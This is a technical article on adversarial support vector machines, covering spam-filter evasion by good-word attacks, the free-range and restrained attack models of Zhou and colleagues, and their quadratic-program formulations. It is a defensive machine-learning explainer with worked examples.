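# Adversarial support vector machines under free-range and restrained attack models

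## Support vector machines and opponents who alter their data

An adversarial support vector machine (AD-SVM) is a linear classifier trained on the assumption that an opponent will alter malicious examples before they reach it. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) introduced the method in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* for tasks such as spam filtering, intrusion detection and credit card fraud detection, where somebody gains each time the classifier lets a bad item through. One version guards against free-range attacks, in which the opponent may move an example towards any extreme of the data's range, and the other against restrained attacks, in which the opponent moves it only part of the way towards a legitimate target. Both start from the ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting items into two classes.

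### The ordinary support vector machine

An SVM works on numbers, so someone must first turn each item into a fixed list of them, called its feature vector. For e-mail, one feature might be the percentage of a message's words that are "free". *Spambase*, a public collection of 4,601 messages in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has 57 features per message. In it, the word "george" and the area code "650" are signs of legitimate mail because the legitimate messages came from filed work and personal e-mail.

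A linear classifier has one weight for each feature. For a message x with d features, its score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. A score of zero or more earns the label +1, malicious, and a negative score earns −1, benign. The points with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane in general.

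As an invented example, a spam filter has three features, the percentages of a message's words that are "free", "money" and "george". Their weights are 1, 1.5 and −2, and b = −1. A 100-word spam message that contains "free" twice and "money" once scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it.

Many boundaries may separate the same training examples, and an SVM uses the one with the widest empty strip around it. The distance from a point x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so they can be scaled so that the nearest training points on the two sides score exactly +1 and −1. Each of these points then lies 1/||w|| from the boundary, so the strip, or margin, is 2/||w|| wide. A shorter weight vector therefore gives a wider margin, and training minimises ½||w||² while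 keeping the score of every malicious training point at least 1 and that of every benign one at most −1.

Real data rarely allow this, because the classes overlap. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to such cases. Minimising the number of training errors is computationally intractable in general, so they minimised the total amount by which points fall short of the margin. In the form now usual, the shortfall of a point x with label y is its hinge loss:

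max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

A malicious point that scores 2.5 has no loss. One that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though its label is right, since it lies inside the margin, and one that scores −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. The soft-margin SVM minimises the sum

½||w||² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) write the same problem with a slack variable ξᵢ for each training point. They minimise ½||w||² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. Because C is positive, each ξᵢ equals the hinge loss at the minimum, so the two forms have the same solution. The slack form has a quadratic objective and only linear constraints, which standard solvers handle well. Zhou and colleagues put their learners into this form.

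The constant C sets the penalty for a shortfall. A large C makes the boundary fit the training data more closely and shrinks the margin, while a small C keeps the margin wide and leaves more points inside it or on the wrong side. C is unrelated to attacks, but the similar-looking constants C_f, C_δ and C_ξ in the two attack models describe how strong an attack the defender expects.

Only points on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine the solution. If a spam message's score fell from 2.5 to 1.1, the trained classifier would be the same. The objective does not measure how easily an opponent could then alter the message enough to cross the boundary.

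### Evasion and the good-word attack

Anyone who trains a classifier like this assumes that the training examples and later inputs come from the same probability distribution, a property Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. Cross-validation, the usual way to test a classifier on held-back data, depends on the same assumption. Ordinary noise does little harm to it, but a spammer who rewrites messages to get past the filter violates it.

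Suppose the spammer in the example appends the word "george" twice. The message now has 102 words, and the three percentages are about 1.96, 0.98 and 1.96. The score falls to 1.96 + 1.47 − 3.92 − 1, or roughly −1.5, and the message passes. In general, adding a displacement δ to a point x changes the score by w·δ, so any δ with w·δ < −(w·x + b) changes the label from malicious to benign. The shortest such δ points directly opposite to w and has length just over (w·x + b)/||w||.

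In the good-word attack, spammers pad spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that spammers adopted it soon after statistical filters appeared. Spammers also broke up incriminating words with stray punctuation. Adding a good word brings in a negative weight, and misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" removes a positive one.

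In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words the attack needs. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter, like a linear SVM, consists of feature weights and a threshold. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Words common in ordinary English text and rare in spam worked much better. Using the best of four public word lists for each filter, Lowd and Meek estimated that adding about 112 words would get the median blocked spam past naive Bayes and about 149 would get it past maximum entropy.

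An attacker who could send test messages to either filter needed only 30 words to get half of the blocked spam past it. This attacker changes a legitimate message, one word at a time, into a spam message until the filter labels it spam, and keeps that version, which is only just spam. Any word that tips this version back to legitimate is a good word, so the attacker can find good words without seeing the filter's weights.

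The word counts describe filters from 2004. A more lasting finding is that a good score on held-back mail is poor evidence that a filter will resist someone who looks for its weights. At the same false-alarm rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it had more extreme negative weights. Its single best word supplied 63% of the weight that the median blocked spam needed to pass, compared with 13% for naive Bayes's best word. Finding those words without feedback was harder, however, and naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat overall with a public word list.

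One response is to retrain often, which helped in Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, but the training data for a new attack arrive only after the attack. Methods for data that drift over time are also insufficient because, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, they let the source of the data change but do not treat the change as a reaction to the classifier. An AD-SVM is an attempt to build that reaction into training before the attack.

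The attacks described above are all evasion attacks, which happen after training has finished. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the training process itself, for instance by planting examples in the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and count the spam-filter work of 2004 and 2005 among the early evasion attacks. The spam-filtering industry has used "poisoning" more loosely. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) applies the term to Lowd and Meek's added words, although their filters were already trained when the words arrived. A padded message can serve both purposes if it gets past one filter and is later used to train the next. The AD-SVM addresses only evasion, with unaltered training data and an adversary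 who acts on the data that come afterwards.

### The game and its worst case

Evasion has the structure of a two-player game. The defender moves first by committing to a classifier, defined by particular values of w and b. The adversary then responds by altering malicious items, and can often study the classifier first. In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi give the example of a spam filter that runs from the day the mail service opens, so spammers can probe it for as long as they like. The adversary cannot alter benign items. A spammer, for example, cannot change the emails that other people send.

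The defender's best choice depends on what the adversary wants. The simplest assumption is that they are playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one loses the other gains. A defender who accepts this assumption expects the adversary to answer any choice with the most damaging response, and so follows the minimax rule of picking the choice for which that response does the least damage.

Suppose filter A has a loss of 1 when spammers send plain spam and 10 when they pad it, while filter B has losses of 3 and 4. The minimax choice is B, because its worst-case loss is 4 and A's is 10. But if nobody pads, choosing B results in a loss of 3 instead of 1.

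For an SVM the damage is hinge loss, and the minimax problem is to choose w and b so as to minimise

½||w||² + C [ Σ over malicious i of max over allowed δᵢ of max(0, 1 − (w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) + Σ over benign i of max(0, 1 + w·xᵢ + b) ].

The benign terms are those of the ordinary SVM. Each malicious term includes a displacement δᵢ, which the adversary picks from an allowed set. Lowering a malicious point's score, w·x + b, never reduces its hinge loss, so the adversary's best choice is the allowed displacement that gives the lowest score. The defender trains as if every malicious point already had this worst-case score. Adding a fixed batch of altered spam to the training data would be less effective, because the worst displacement depends on w. For example, if the defender reduces the weight on "george", the spammer switches to another word.

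Spammers want sales and gain nothing from the defender's losses in themselves, so the game between them is not zero-sum. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this with an adversary that incurs a loss for each feature it changes and gains something when a malicious item passes. It leaves the item alone if the losses would exceed the gain. They also assumed that each player knows all the other's losses and gains, and admitted that this is unlikely in practice.

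Those costs reflect a trade-off that any evader faces between avoiding detection and profiting from the attack. A spammer will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. Zhou and colleagues give the case of a thief with a stolen credit card, who can pass for the owner by spending the "right" amount but gives up part of the profit, which they call a loss of malicious utility. The size of the loss depends on the disguise. A spammer loses little by adding thirty words to the foot of an e-mail, while a thief who spends like the owner may have hardly any reason to steal the card.

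A minimax problem can represent this trade-off only through the set of displacements the adversary is allowed, because the adversary always chooses the most harmful one in that set. If the set is too small, real attacks will go beyond those the defender trained for. If it is too large, the defender, like the owner of filter B, ends up worse off for guarding against attacks that would ruin the attacker's own message.

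The 2012 paper is about how to define this set. Yan Zhou, Murat Kantarcioglu and Bhavani Thuraisingham of the University of Texas at Dallas and Bowei Xi of Purdue University presented it in Beijing that August at KDD, a data-mining conference. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton had already studied the contest between adversary and data miner in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. Minimax training also predates the paper. In 2006, for example, Globerson and Roweis trained an SVM against an opponent who could delete a limited number of features.

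Zhou and her co-authors objected that much of the earlier work assumed too much, such as unlimited computing power or players who know everything about each other. They made no specific assumption about what the adversary knows of the classifier, only that the adversary loses something by altering malicious data. Before training, the defender chooses how severe an attack to expect by setting C_f for the free-range attack, and C_δ or C_ξ for the restrained one.

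## The free-range attack and the classifier trained against it

In a free-range attack, the adversary may move each feature of a malicious point towards either end of that feature's range. Let x_ij be the value of feature j in malicious point i, and let x_min,j and x_max,j be the lowest and highest values that the feature can take. Zhou and colleagues limit the displacement δ_ij by

C_f (x_min,j − x_ij) ≤ δ_ij ≤ C_f (x_max,j − x_ij), for every feature j,

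where C_f is a number from 0 to 1. The ranges are the walls of the feature box, the set of points whose every feature lies between its minimum and its maximum. At C_f = 0 the malicious points stay where they are, and at C_f = 1 they can go anywhere in the box. At C_f = 0.2, each feature can cover up to a fifth of its distance to either wall.

The invented spam filter from earlier has weights of 1 for "free", 1.5 for "money" and −2 for "george", with b = −1. In this example, "free" makes up between 0 and 4% of the words in a message, "money" between 0 and 2%, and "george" between 0 and 3%. The spam message that scored 2.5 had values of 2, 1 and 0 for these words. At C_f = 0.2, the spammer may change "free" by up to 0.4 in either direction and "money" by up to 0.2 in either direction. The spammer may also raise "george" by up to 0.6, but cannot lower it because it is already at its minimum.

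The free-range model limits each feature separately and sets no limit on the total change, so an adversary can push all 57 Spambase features to their limits at once. The points within reach form a smaller copy of the feature box, with sides C_f times as long. This smaller box is the same size for every malicious point, but a point close to a wall of the feature box can move mostly away from that wall.

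Other accounts of the model are less precise. Kantarcioglu and Xi's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*, describe a free-range adversary as able to move malicious data anywhere in the domain, which is true only when C_f = 1. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) cites the 2012 paper for its minimax problem but keeps each altered point within a straight-line distance ε of the original. That region is a ball with the same width in every direction, regardless of the features' ranges.

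### Setting the ranges

The model works only if every feature has a finite range. A normally distributed feature doesn't, so Zhou and colleagues suggest bounding it at its 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, the values below which 1% and 99% of the data fall.

This choice matters as much as C_f does, because C_f limits the attack to a fraction of the range. A ten-word note that mentions George three times has a "george" value of 30. If the defender used the highest observed value as the maximum, that one note would increase the range from 3 to 30. At C_f = 0.2, the spammer could then raise "george" by 6 points instead of 0.6, so the defender would be preparing for a far stronger attack with the same C_f.

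Quantiles also work poorly for word counts, which are far from normally distributed. If fewer than 1% of messages contain a certain word, both of its quantiles are zero and its range has no width. Under the model, spammers then cannot add the word, even though they would look for rare words that appear only in legitimate mail.

If a malicious point lies outside the box, the modeled attack can make it easier to catch. Suppose a feature has a negative weight and a value above its assumed maximum. Both limits on δ_ij are then negative whenever C_f is above zero, so the adversary has to lower the feature, which raises the point's score. A defender can avoid this by clipping the malicious training values to the box first, or by widening the allowed interval so that it always includes zero.

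Zhou and colleagues allow C_f to be a vector with a separate value for each feature, because in many applications some attributes can clearly change and others cannot. A value of zero means the feature cannot change. Even then, the same fraction governs movement towards a feature's minimum and its maximum, whereas a spammer can add good words to a message far more easily than remove the sales pitch. A separate fraction for each direction would represent this, and the derivations below would hold with only a change of notation.

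### What the adversary has to know

According to Zhou and colleagues, a free-range adversary needs to know only the valid range of each feature, not what benign data look like. The ranges are enough to keep an attack within the limits, but to choose the most damaging one, the adversary must also know the sign of each feature's weight in the classifier, though not its size. The defender therefore trains against an adversary who knows more than the ranges but less than the full classifier, namely the sign of every weight. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who found good words by sending test messages, was collecting this kind of information.

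The limits on δ_ij are the only part of the model that reflects what the attacker gives up by changing the data. *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi's survey of their own work, gives the example of an intruder who copies sensitive data out of a network. Slowing the download makes it harder to detect, but at a speed of zero the intruder gets no data. If download speed is a feature with a minimum of zero, a free-range attack at C_f = 1 can still set it to zero, and the defender has to guard against that pointless move.

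### The worst case in closed form

For given weights, the adversary wants to make the change in score, w·δ_i, as low as possible. The change is a sum of one term per feature, w_j δ_ij, and each constraint applies to only one feature, so the adversary can minimise each term separately.

If w_j is positive, a lower feature value means a lower score. The best displacement is then C_f (x_min,j − x_ij), and the feature ends at

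x_ij + C_f (x_min,j − x_ij) = (1 − C_f) x_ij + C_f x_min,j.

If w_j is negative, the best displacement is C_f (x_max,j − x_ij), and the feature ends at (1 − C_f) x_ij + C_f x_max,j. If w_j is zero, moving the feature makes no difference.

Now let v(w) be the corner of the feature box with the lowest score. It has the minimum value of every feature with a positive weight and the maximum value of every feature with a negative one. The worst allowed position of the malicious point is

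(1 − C_f) x_i + C_f v(w),

which lies on the straight line from x_i to the corner, a fraction C_f of the way along. Because the score is linear, the worst-case score is the same mixture of two scores:

(1 − C_f)(w·x_i + b) + C_f (w·v(w) + b).

In the example, v(w) is the point (0, 0, 3), a message with no "free", no "money" and 3% "george". Its score is −6 − 1 = −7. At C_f = 0.2 the spam moves from (2, 1, 0) to (1.6, 0.8, 0.6), and its score falls to 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 7 = 0.6. The filter still blocks it, but its hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.4, so it now affects training. Once C_f exceeds 2.5/9.5, or about 0.26, the worst-case score is negative and the message gets through.

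The corner v(w) depends on the signs of the weights and not on x_i, so the attack moves every malicious point towards the same corner. This multiplies the distance between any two malicious points by 1 − C_f. At C_f = 1 they all reach the corner, so a crude advertisement and a carefully disguised one become identical.

This corner may lie well beyond all the benign data. No point in the box has a lower score, so the classifier rates v(w) at least as benign as any legitimate message in the box. The combination of values is also extreme. If ten good words were independent of one another, the chance that a legitimate message used all ten at or above their 0.99 quantiles would be 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. An actual spammer only needs to cross the boundary, but the free-range defender counts the full distance to the corner as a loss. As a result, at high C_f the classifier collapses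 and gives every input the same label.

Sometimes the corner does not correspond to any possible object. Most of the features in Spambase are percentages of the words in a message, and if dozens of good words all took their maximum share, the total might exceed 100%. Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on a web-spam collection, whose features are counts rescaled so that each page's feature vector has length one. Most points in a box do not have length one, including most of those on the way to a corner. The constraint lets an attacker set each feature independently, but in both collections the features depend on one another.

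### From a minimax problem to a quadratic program

The closed form gives the training problem directly. The defender chooses w and b to minimise

½||w||² + C [ Σ over malicious i of max(0, 1 − (1 − C_f)(w·x_i + b) − C_f (w·v(w) + b)) + Σ over benign i of max(0, 1 + w·x_i + b) ].

Since v(w) jumps to another corner whenever a weight changes sign, this may look hard to minimise. In fact the problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global one. The corner's contribution can be written as

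w·v(w) = Σ_j min(w_j x_min,j, w_j x_max,j).

Each term is the minimum of two linear functions of w_j, so it is concave and continuous, with a kink where w_j is zero. The minus sign in the loss makes it convex, and it stays convex after adding linear terms and taking the maximum of the result and zero.

Zhou and colleagues took a longer route, through linear-programming duality, to a form that a standard solver accepts. They began by writing the losses of both classes as one expression. The factor ½(1 + y_i) equals 1 for a malicious point and 0 for a benign one, so the loss of any training point is

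max over allowed δ_i of max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) − ½(1 + y_i) w·δ_i).

The displacement affects only the last term, and the worst case is the δ_i that minimises ½(1 + y_i) w·δ_i. This inner minimisation is bilinear because it multiplies the unknown w by the unknown δ_i, and a quadratic-programming solver cannot handle such a product in the constraints.

The defender also cannot treat δ_i as another variable in the minimisation. Minimising the total loss over δ_i would produce displacements that help the defender by moving spam further onto the spam side. The adversary's choice must be formulated so that minimising the loss still yields the worst case for the defender.

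Duality provides that form. With w fixed, the inner problem is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Take a malicious point, and for each feature choose two numbers, u_ij and v_ij, neither of them negative. (The letters are those of the 2012 paper, and v_ij has no connection with the corner v(w).) Multiplying the lower limit on δ_ij by u_ij and the upper limit by v_ij, and subtracting the second inequality from the first, gives

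(u_ij − v_ij) δ_ij ≥ C_f [ u_ij (x_min,j − x_ij) − v_ij (x_max,j − x_ij) ].

If u_ij − v_ij = w_j, the left-hand side is w_j δ_ij. Adding up the features then gives a lower bound on w·δ_i that holds for every allowed displacement, so no attack can reduce the score by more than

Σ_j C_f [ v_ij (x_max,j − x_ij) − u_ij (x_min,j − x_ij) ].

Different choices of u and v give different bounds, and the dual problem is to find the tightest one. Because this linear program has a finite solution, the tightest bound equals the true worst case. The dual therefore expresses the adversary's greatest possible damage as the minimum of a sum. The defender is already minimising, so we can combine the two minimisations into one.

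The paper uses the symbol g_i for two versions of the dual, a maximum and a minimum, which are negatives of each other. The maximum is the change in score, and the minimum is the size of the reduction. The rest of the derivation uses the minimum, which the paper calls t_i, so a reimplementation that uses the maximum instead would have the wrong sign.

The last step replaces each hinge loss with a slack variable ξ_i, as in the ordinary soft-margin SVM. The result is to minimise

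½||w||² + C Σ_i ξ_i

over w, b, ξ, t, u and v, subject to these constraints for every training point i:

ξ_i ≥ 0

ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + t_i

t_i ≥ Σ_j C_f [ v_ij (x_max,j − x_ij) − u_ij (x_min,j − x_ij) ]

u_i − v_i = ½(1 + y_i) w

u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0, in every component.

The ranges, the training points and C_f are known, so all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The objective is also convex and quadratic, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, like that of an ordinary SVM.

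### Recovering the closed form

Eliminating u and v shows that the two routes agree. For a malicious point, u_ij − v_ij must equal w_j. Raising both numbers by the same amount a keeps the difference but adds C_f a (x_max,j − x_min,j) to the bound on t_i, which can only increase the loss. The smallest bound therefore has at least one of the two at zero:

u_ij = max(w_j, 0) and v_ij = max(−w_j, 0).

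A positive weight then contributes C_f w_j (x_ij − x_min,j) to t_i. Subtracting this from w_j x_ij leaves w_j [(1 − C_f) x_ij + C_f x_min,j]. A negative weight contributes C_f |w_j| (x_max,j − x_ij), and the same subtraction leaves w_j [(1 − C_f) x_ij + C_f x_max,j]. Summing these terms over the features and adding b gives the score of the point (1 − C_f) x_i + C_f v(w), as before.

In the example, u = (1, 1.5, 0) and v = (0, 0, 2), so t = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 + 2 × 3) = 1.9. The worst-case score is 2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6, the same as before.

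For a benign point, the right-hand side of the equality is zero, so u_i = v_i and the smallest possible t_i is zero. The point then has its ordinary hinge loss, which is correct because the adversary cannot alter it. The u and v variables of benign points don't affect the solution, so an implementation can omit them.

A solver may still return values of u and v that differ from these formulas. If a malicious point stays outside the margin even in its worst position, t_i can be somewhat larger than necessary without adding any loss. This doesn't change the optimal weights, so the worst-case scores computed from w and b are correct even when t_i is too large.

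### The size of the program

The published form has two auxiliary variables, u and v, for every feature of every training point, or 2 × n × d variables for n points and d features. Zhou and colleagues set aside half of the 350,000 web-spam pages for training and trained each classifier on 2% of that half, or 3,500 pages. With 254 features, that makes 2 × 3,500 × 254 = 1,778,000 auxiliary variables, while the boundary itself is described by 255 numbers. The equality that ties u and v to w adds 889,000 constraints.

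Nearly all of this is redundant. In the solution above, u_ij and v_ij are the positive and negative parts of w_j, which are the same for every malicious point. A program can therefore store them once. Write w = p − q, where p and q have no negative components, and for each malicious point let l_i and h_i be the lowest and highest positions its features can reach:

l_i = (1 − C_f) x_i + C_f x_min and h_i = (1 − C_f) x_i + C_f x_max.

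The worst-case score is then p·l_i − q·h_i + b, and the training problem is to minimise ½||p − q||² + C Σ_i ξ_i subject to

p·l_i − q·h_i + b ≥ 1 − ξ_i for malicious points,

(p − q)·x_i + b ≤ −1 + ξ_i for benign points,

with p, q and ξ all at least zero. Nothing forces p_j or q_j to be zero, but if both were positive, lowering them by the same amount would leave w alone and could only raise the worst-case scores. The solver gains nothing from the overlap, and the optimal boundary is the same as in the published form.

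This device predates the AD-SVM. Angulo, Anguita and González (2007), in *Interval discriminant analysis using Support Vector Machines*, used it in a classifier for imprecise data, where each feature is an interval. They counted 2·n·d parameters with separate dual variables for every training item. Splitting the weights reduced that to 2·d and cut the number of constraints from (2d + 1)n to n + 2d.

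The split form of the AD-SVM has 2d + 1 + n variables, n of which are slacks. The table compares the total number of variables in the split and published forms. The first two rows are for the training samples that Zhou and her co-authors used (for Spambase, a tenth of half the collection), and the third is for the whole training half of the web-spam data.

| Training data | Points | Features | Variables, published form | Variables, split weights |
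|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase sample | 230 | 57 | 26,738 | 345 |
| Web-spam sample | 3,500 | 254 | 1,785,255 | 4,009 |
| Web-spam training half | 175,000 | 254 | 89,250,255 | 175,509 |

The published form works for a few hundred e-mails but would be a serious obstacle for the full web-spam collection, even though an SVM with split weights is not much larger than an ordinary SVM on the same data.

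Zhou and colleagues implemented their learners in CVX, a Matlab package for specifying and solving convex programs. CVX accepts the objective and constraints almost as they appear on paper, so the published form is easy to enter and check. The split form is just as easy to enter.

The closed form also allows training without auxiliary variables. At each step, an algorithm can use the signs of the current weights to find the corner v(w), move every malicious point a fraction C_f of the way there, and adjust w and b to reduce the hinge loss on the moved points. All malicious points share the same corner, so finding it takes one pass over the weights, regardless of the number of training points. This is a subgradient method, a standard way to minimise convex functions with kinks, and with suitably shrinking steps it approaches the same optimum as the quadratic program.

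## The restrained attack and the classifier trained against it

In a restrained attack, the adversary picks a benign target point and may move each feature of a malicious point only towards the target's value, usually part of the way. Larger changes make the point less useful to the adversary, so Zhou and colleagues assume that a feature far from its target value covers a smaller share of the distance than one close to it.

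In their tutorial slides, Kantarcioglu and Xi call the restrained attack model a "targeted attack". That name can mislead, because security researchers also use it for attacks that concentrate on a small set of points, as in the taxonomy that Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) describe in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*. A restrained attack, however, can alter every malicious point.

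### The target point

Let x^t_i be the target for malicious point i, and x^t_ij its value for feature j. Ideally the adversary would choose each target to gain as much as possible at the lowest cost, but that takes a great deal of knowledge about the feature space and sometimes about the classifier. Zhou and colleagues suggest three easier choices:

- the estimated centroid of the benign data, which is the average of each feature over the benign examples
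- a benign example that the adversary has observed
- an artificial point generated from an estimate of the benign distribution.

The target may be a rough guess, or a very accurate one if the adversary knows exactly what is in the training data. In practice, the defender has to choose the target for the adversary before training starts. Zhou and colleagues used the benign centroid in their experiments. They also tried random benign points and report similar results, but give no figures.

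The centroid is easy to compute, and one odd message hardly affects it. Among 1,000 benign messages, the ten-word note that stretched the range of "george" from 3 to 30 in the free-range model raises the average by only about 0.03. The restrained model doesn't use minimum and maximum values, so the defender doesn't have to set them.

However, the centroid may not resemble any actual message. If "george" makes up 2% of the words in half the legitimate messages and never appears in the rest, its value in the centroid is 1%, which is typical of neither group. Spammers can also imitate one message instead of the average. Jorgensen and colleagues recount a 2005 experiment in which Webb and others mixed spam with portions of legitimate messages. The accuracy of four filters, which had been as high as 98% on ordinary mail, fell to between 50% and 75%. A sampled benign message models that attack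 more closely than the centroid does.

### How far each feature may move

The restrained model limits the displacement δ_ij by

0 ≤ (x^t_ij − x_ij) δ_ij ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ r_ij)(x^t_ij − x_ij)², for every feature j,

where

r_ij = |x^t_ij − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|)

and C_ξ and C_δ are numbers from 0 to 1.

The left-hand inequality sets the direction. The product (x^t_ij − x_ij) δ_ij is negative whenever the feature moves away from its target, so the adversary can only move towards it. Dividing everything by the gap x^t_ij − x_ij, if it isn't zero, shows what the right-hand inequality does. The feature may cover any fraction of the gap from zero up to

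m_ij = C_ξ (1 − C_δ r_ij).

The quantity r_ij measures the gap between the two values relative to their size. Its sum over all features is the Canberra distance, a standard measure. r_ij is 0 when the two values are equal and nonzero, and 1 when they have opposite signs or exactly one of them is zero. If both are positive, r_ij depends only on their ratio. It is 1/3 for a feature at twice its target value, 0.6 at four times, and about 0.82 at ten times.

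C_δ sets how strongly r_ij limits a feature's movement. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0, every feature can move all the way to its target. If C_δ is raised to 1, a feature at twice its target value can cover two-thirds of the gap, and one at ten times its target can cover only 18%. Zhou and colleagues interpret C_δ as a measure of how much malicious utility the adversary will give up to cross the boundary. A larger C_δ means the adversary will give up less, so the attack is weaker.

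They also write that the displacement gets smaller as the two values get further apart. The allowed fraction of the gap does shrink, but the allowed distance can grow. With a target of 0.5 and C_δ = 1, a value of 2 can fall by 0.6, and a value of 5 by about 0.82. For any value above a positive target, the allowed fall grows with the gap, although at C_δ = 1 it never reaches twice the target value.

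The restrained model includes C_ξ because C_δ has little effect when the classes lie close together. If a malicious value is 1 and its target is 0.8, r_ij is only 0.11, so even at C_δ = 1 the feature can cover 89% of the gap. Near the boundary, a slight change is enough to get a malicious point across, so Zhou and colleagues considered such an attack more aggressive than the adversary needs. They could have allowed C_δ to exceed 1, but preferred a separate discount factor as simpler. A C_δ above 1 would also have made the constraints contradictory where r_ij = 1, because the upper limit would be negative while the lower limit was still zero, and no displacement, not even δ_ij = 0, would satisfy both. C_ξ avoids this by multiplying the fraction of the gap that each feature can cover by the same number, and a larger C_ξ means a stronger attack.

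The defender needs to tune only one of the two parameters and can fix the other at 1. Zhou and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to decide which one to tune. Either can also be a vector with a separate value for each feature, like C_f.

The restrained model rules out changes to the data beyond a set limit but does not penalise changes within it, whereas the adversary that Dalvi and colleagues modelled is penalised for each feature it changes. In their 2019 survey of game-theoretic methods, Zhou and colleagues describe the restrained model as penalising irrational changes, which is not strictly accurate.

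### The worst case in closed form

The constraint limits each feature separately, as in the free-range model, so the adversary can again minimise the score one feature at a time. Moving feature j all the way to its target would change the score by w_j (x^t_ij − x_ij). If this number is negative, the adversary moves the feature as far as allowed, a fraction m_ij of the way. Otherwise the feature stays where it is. The worst-case score is therefore

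w·x_i + b + Σ_j m_ij min(0, w_j (x^t_ij − x_ij)).

In the invented spam filter, the weights for "free", "money" and "george" are 1, 1.5 and −2, with b = −1, and the spam message has values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the benign centroid is (0.5, 0.25, 1), which scores −2.125. The values of r_ij are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the features can move up to 70%, 70% and 50% of the way to the centroid. All three movements lower the score, so the attacker makes each in full. The message moves to (0.95, 0.475, 0.5) and its score falls from 2.5 to about −0.34, so the filter lets it through. If C_δ is 1 instead, the limits are 40%, 40% and zero. The message moves only to (1.4, 0.7, 0) and scores 1.45, which is still above the margin of 1, so its hinge loss is zero.

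The adversary leaves some features unchanged because moving them towards their targets would make the message look more like spam. A spam message that never mentions money has a value of 0 for that word, below the benign average of 0.25, so moving towards the target would mean adding a word that counts as a sign of spam. As a result, an altered message can score lower than the target. If C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = 1, the message (2, 0, 0) moves to (0.5, 0, 1) and scores −2.5. To choose which features to move, the adversary must know the sign of each weight as well as the target.

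The positions a malicious point can reach form a box with the original point at one corner. Unlike in the free-range model, two malicious points can move different fractions of the way to the same centroid and leave different features unchanged. The worst position usually isn't on the straight line from the point to its target.

### The quadratic program

Zhou and colleagues convert the worst case into linear constraints by duality, as they do for the free-range attack. The targets are fixed before training, so each upper limit in the constraint is a known number:

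e_ij = C_ξ (1 − C_δ r_ij)(x^t_ij − x_ij)².

The program has the same objective and the same hinge-loss constraints as the free-range one. The only changes are in the bound on t_i and the equality that ties u and v to the weights, which become

t_i ≥ Σ_j e_ij u_ij

(v_ij − u_ij)(x^t_ij − x_ij) = ½(1 + y_i) w_j, for every feature j.

This agrees with the closed form for a malicious point whose features all differ from their targets. The smallest u_ij that satisfies the equality is zero if moving the feature towards its target would raise the score, and |w_j| / |x^t_ij − x_ij| if moving it would lower the score. Multiplying the second value by e_ij gives m_ij |w_j| |x^t_ij − x_ij|, the reduction in score found above.

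The smaller program with split weights, w = p − q, works here too. The worst-case score is still p·l_i − q·h_i + b, where l_i and h_i hold the lowest and highest values that each feature can reach. One of the two is now always the original value:

l_ij = x_ij + min(0, m_ij (x^t_ij − x_ij))

h_ij = x_ij + max(0, m_ij (x^t_ij − x_ij)).

A defender who has implemented the split form for one attack model can therefore use it for the other by changing only these two tables of numbers. The number of variables is the same.

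### The effect of moving zero

The restrained constraint also has some awkward consequences, which follow from the published formula but are not findings of Zhou and colleagues. The first is that r_ij depends on where zero lies on a feature's scale.

If a single feature has a benign target of −1 and a malicious value of +1, the gap is 2 and the absolute values add up to 2, so r_ij = 1. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the malicious point can move half-way to the target. Adding 3 to every value of the feature changes the target to 2 and the malicious value to 4. The gap is still 2, but the absolute values now add up to 6, so r_ij = 1/3 and the point can move 1 − 0.5/3, or five-sixths, of the way.

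Adding a constant to the data only relabels the axis. An ordinary SVM learns the same boundary in both cases, with b adjusted for the shift. The free-range limits on movement also stay the same, as long as the feature's bounds shift with the data. Under the restrained model, however, the defender prepares for a much stronger attack. If the added constant is 10 instead of 3, the point can move 95% of the way to its target, and for very large constants C_δ has almost no effect.

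Multiplying every value of a feature by the same positive number does not change r_ij, so the choice of units does not matter. The measure makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as word counts, durations or numbers of bytes. It is much harder to justify for features that have been centred or shifted before training.

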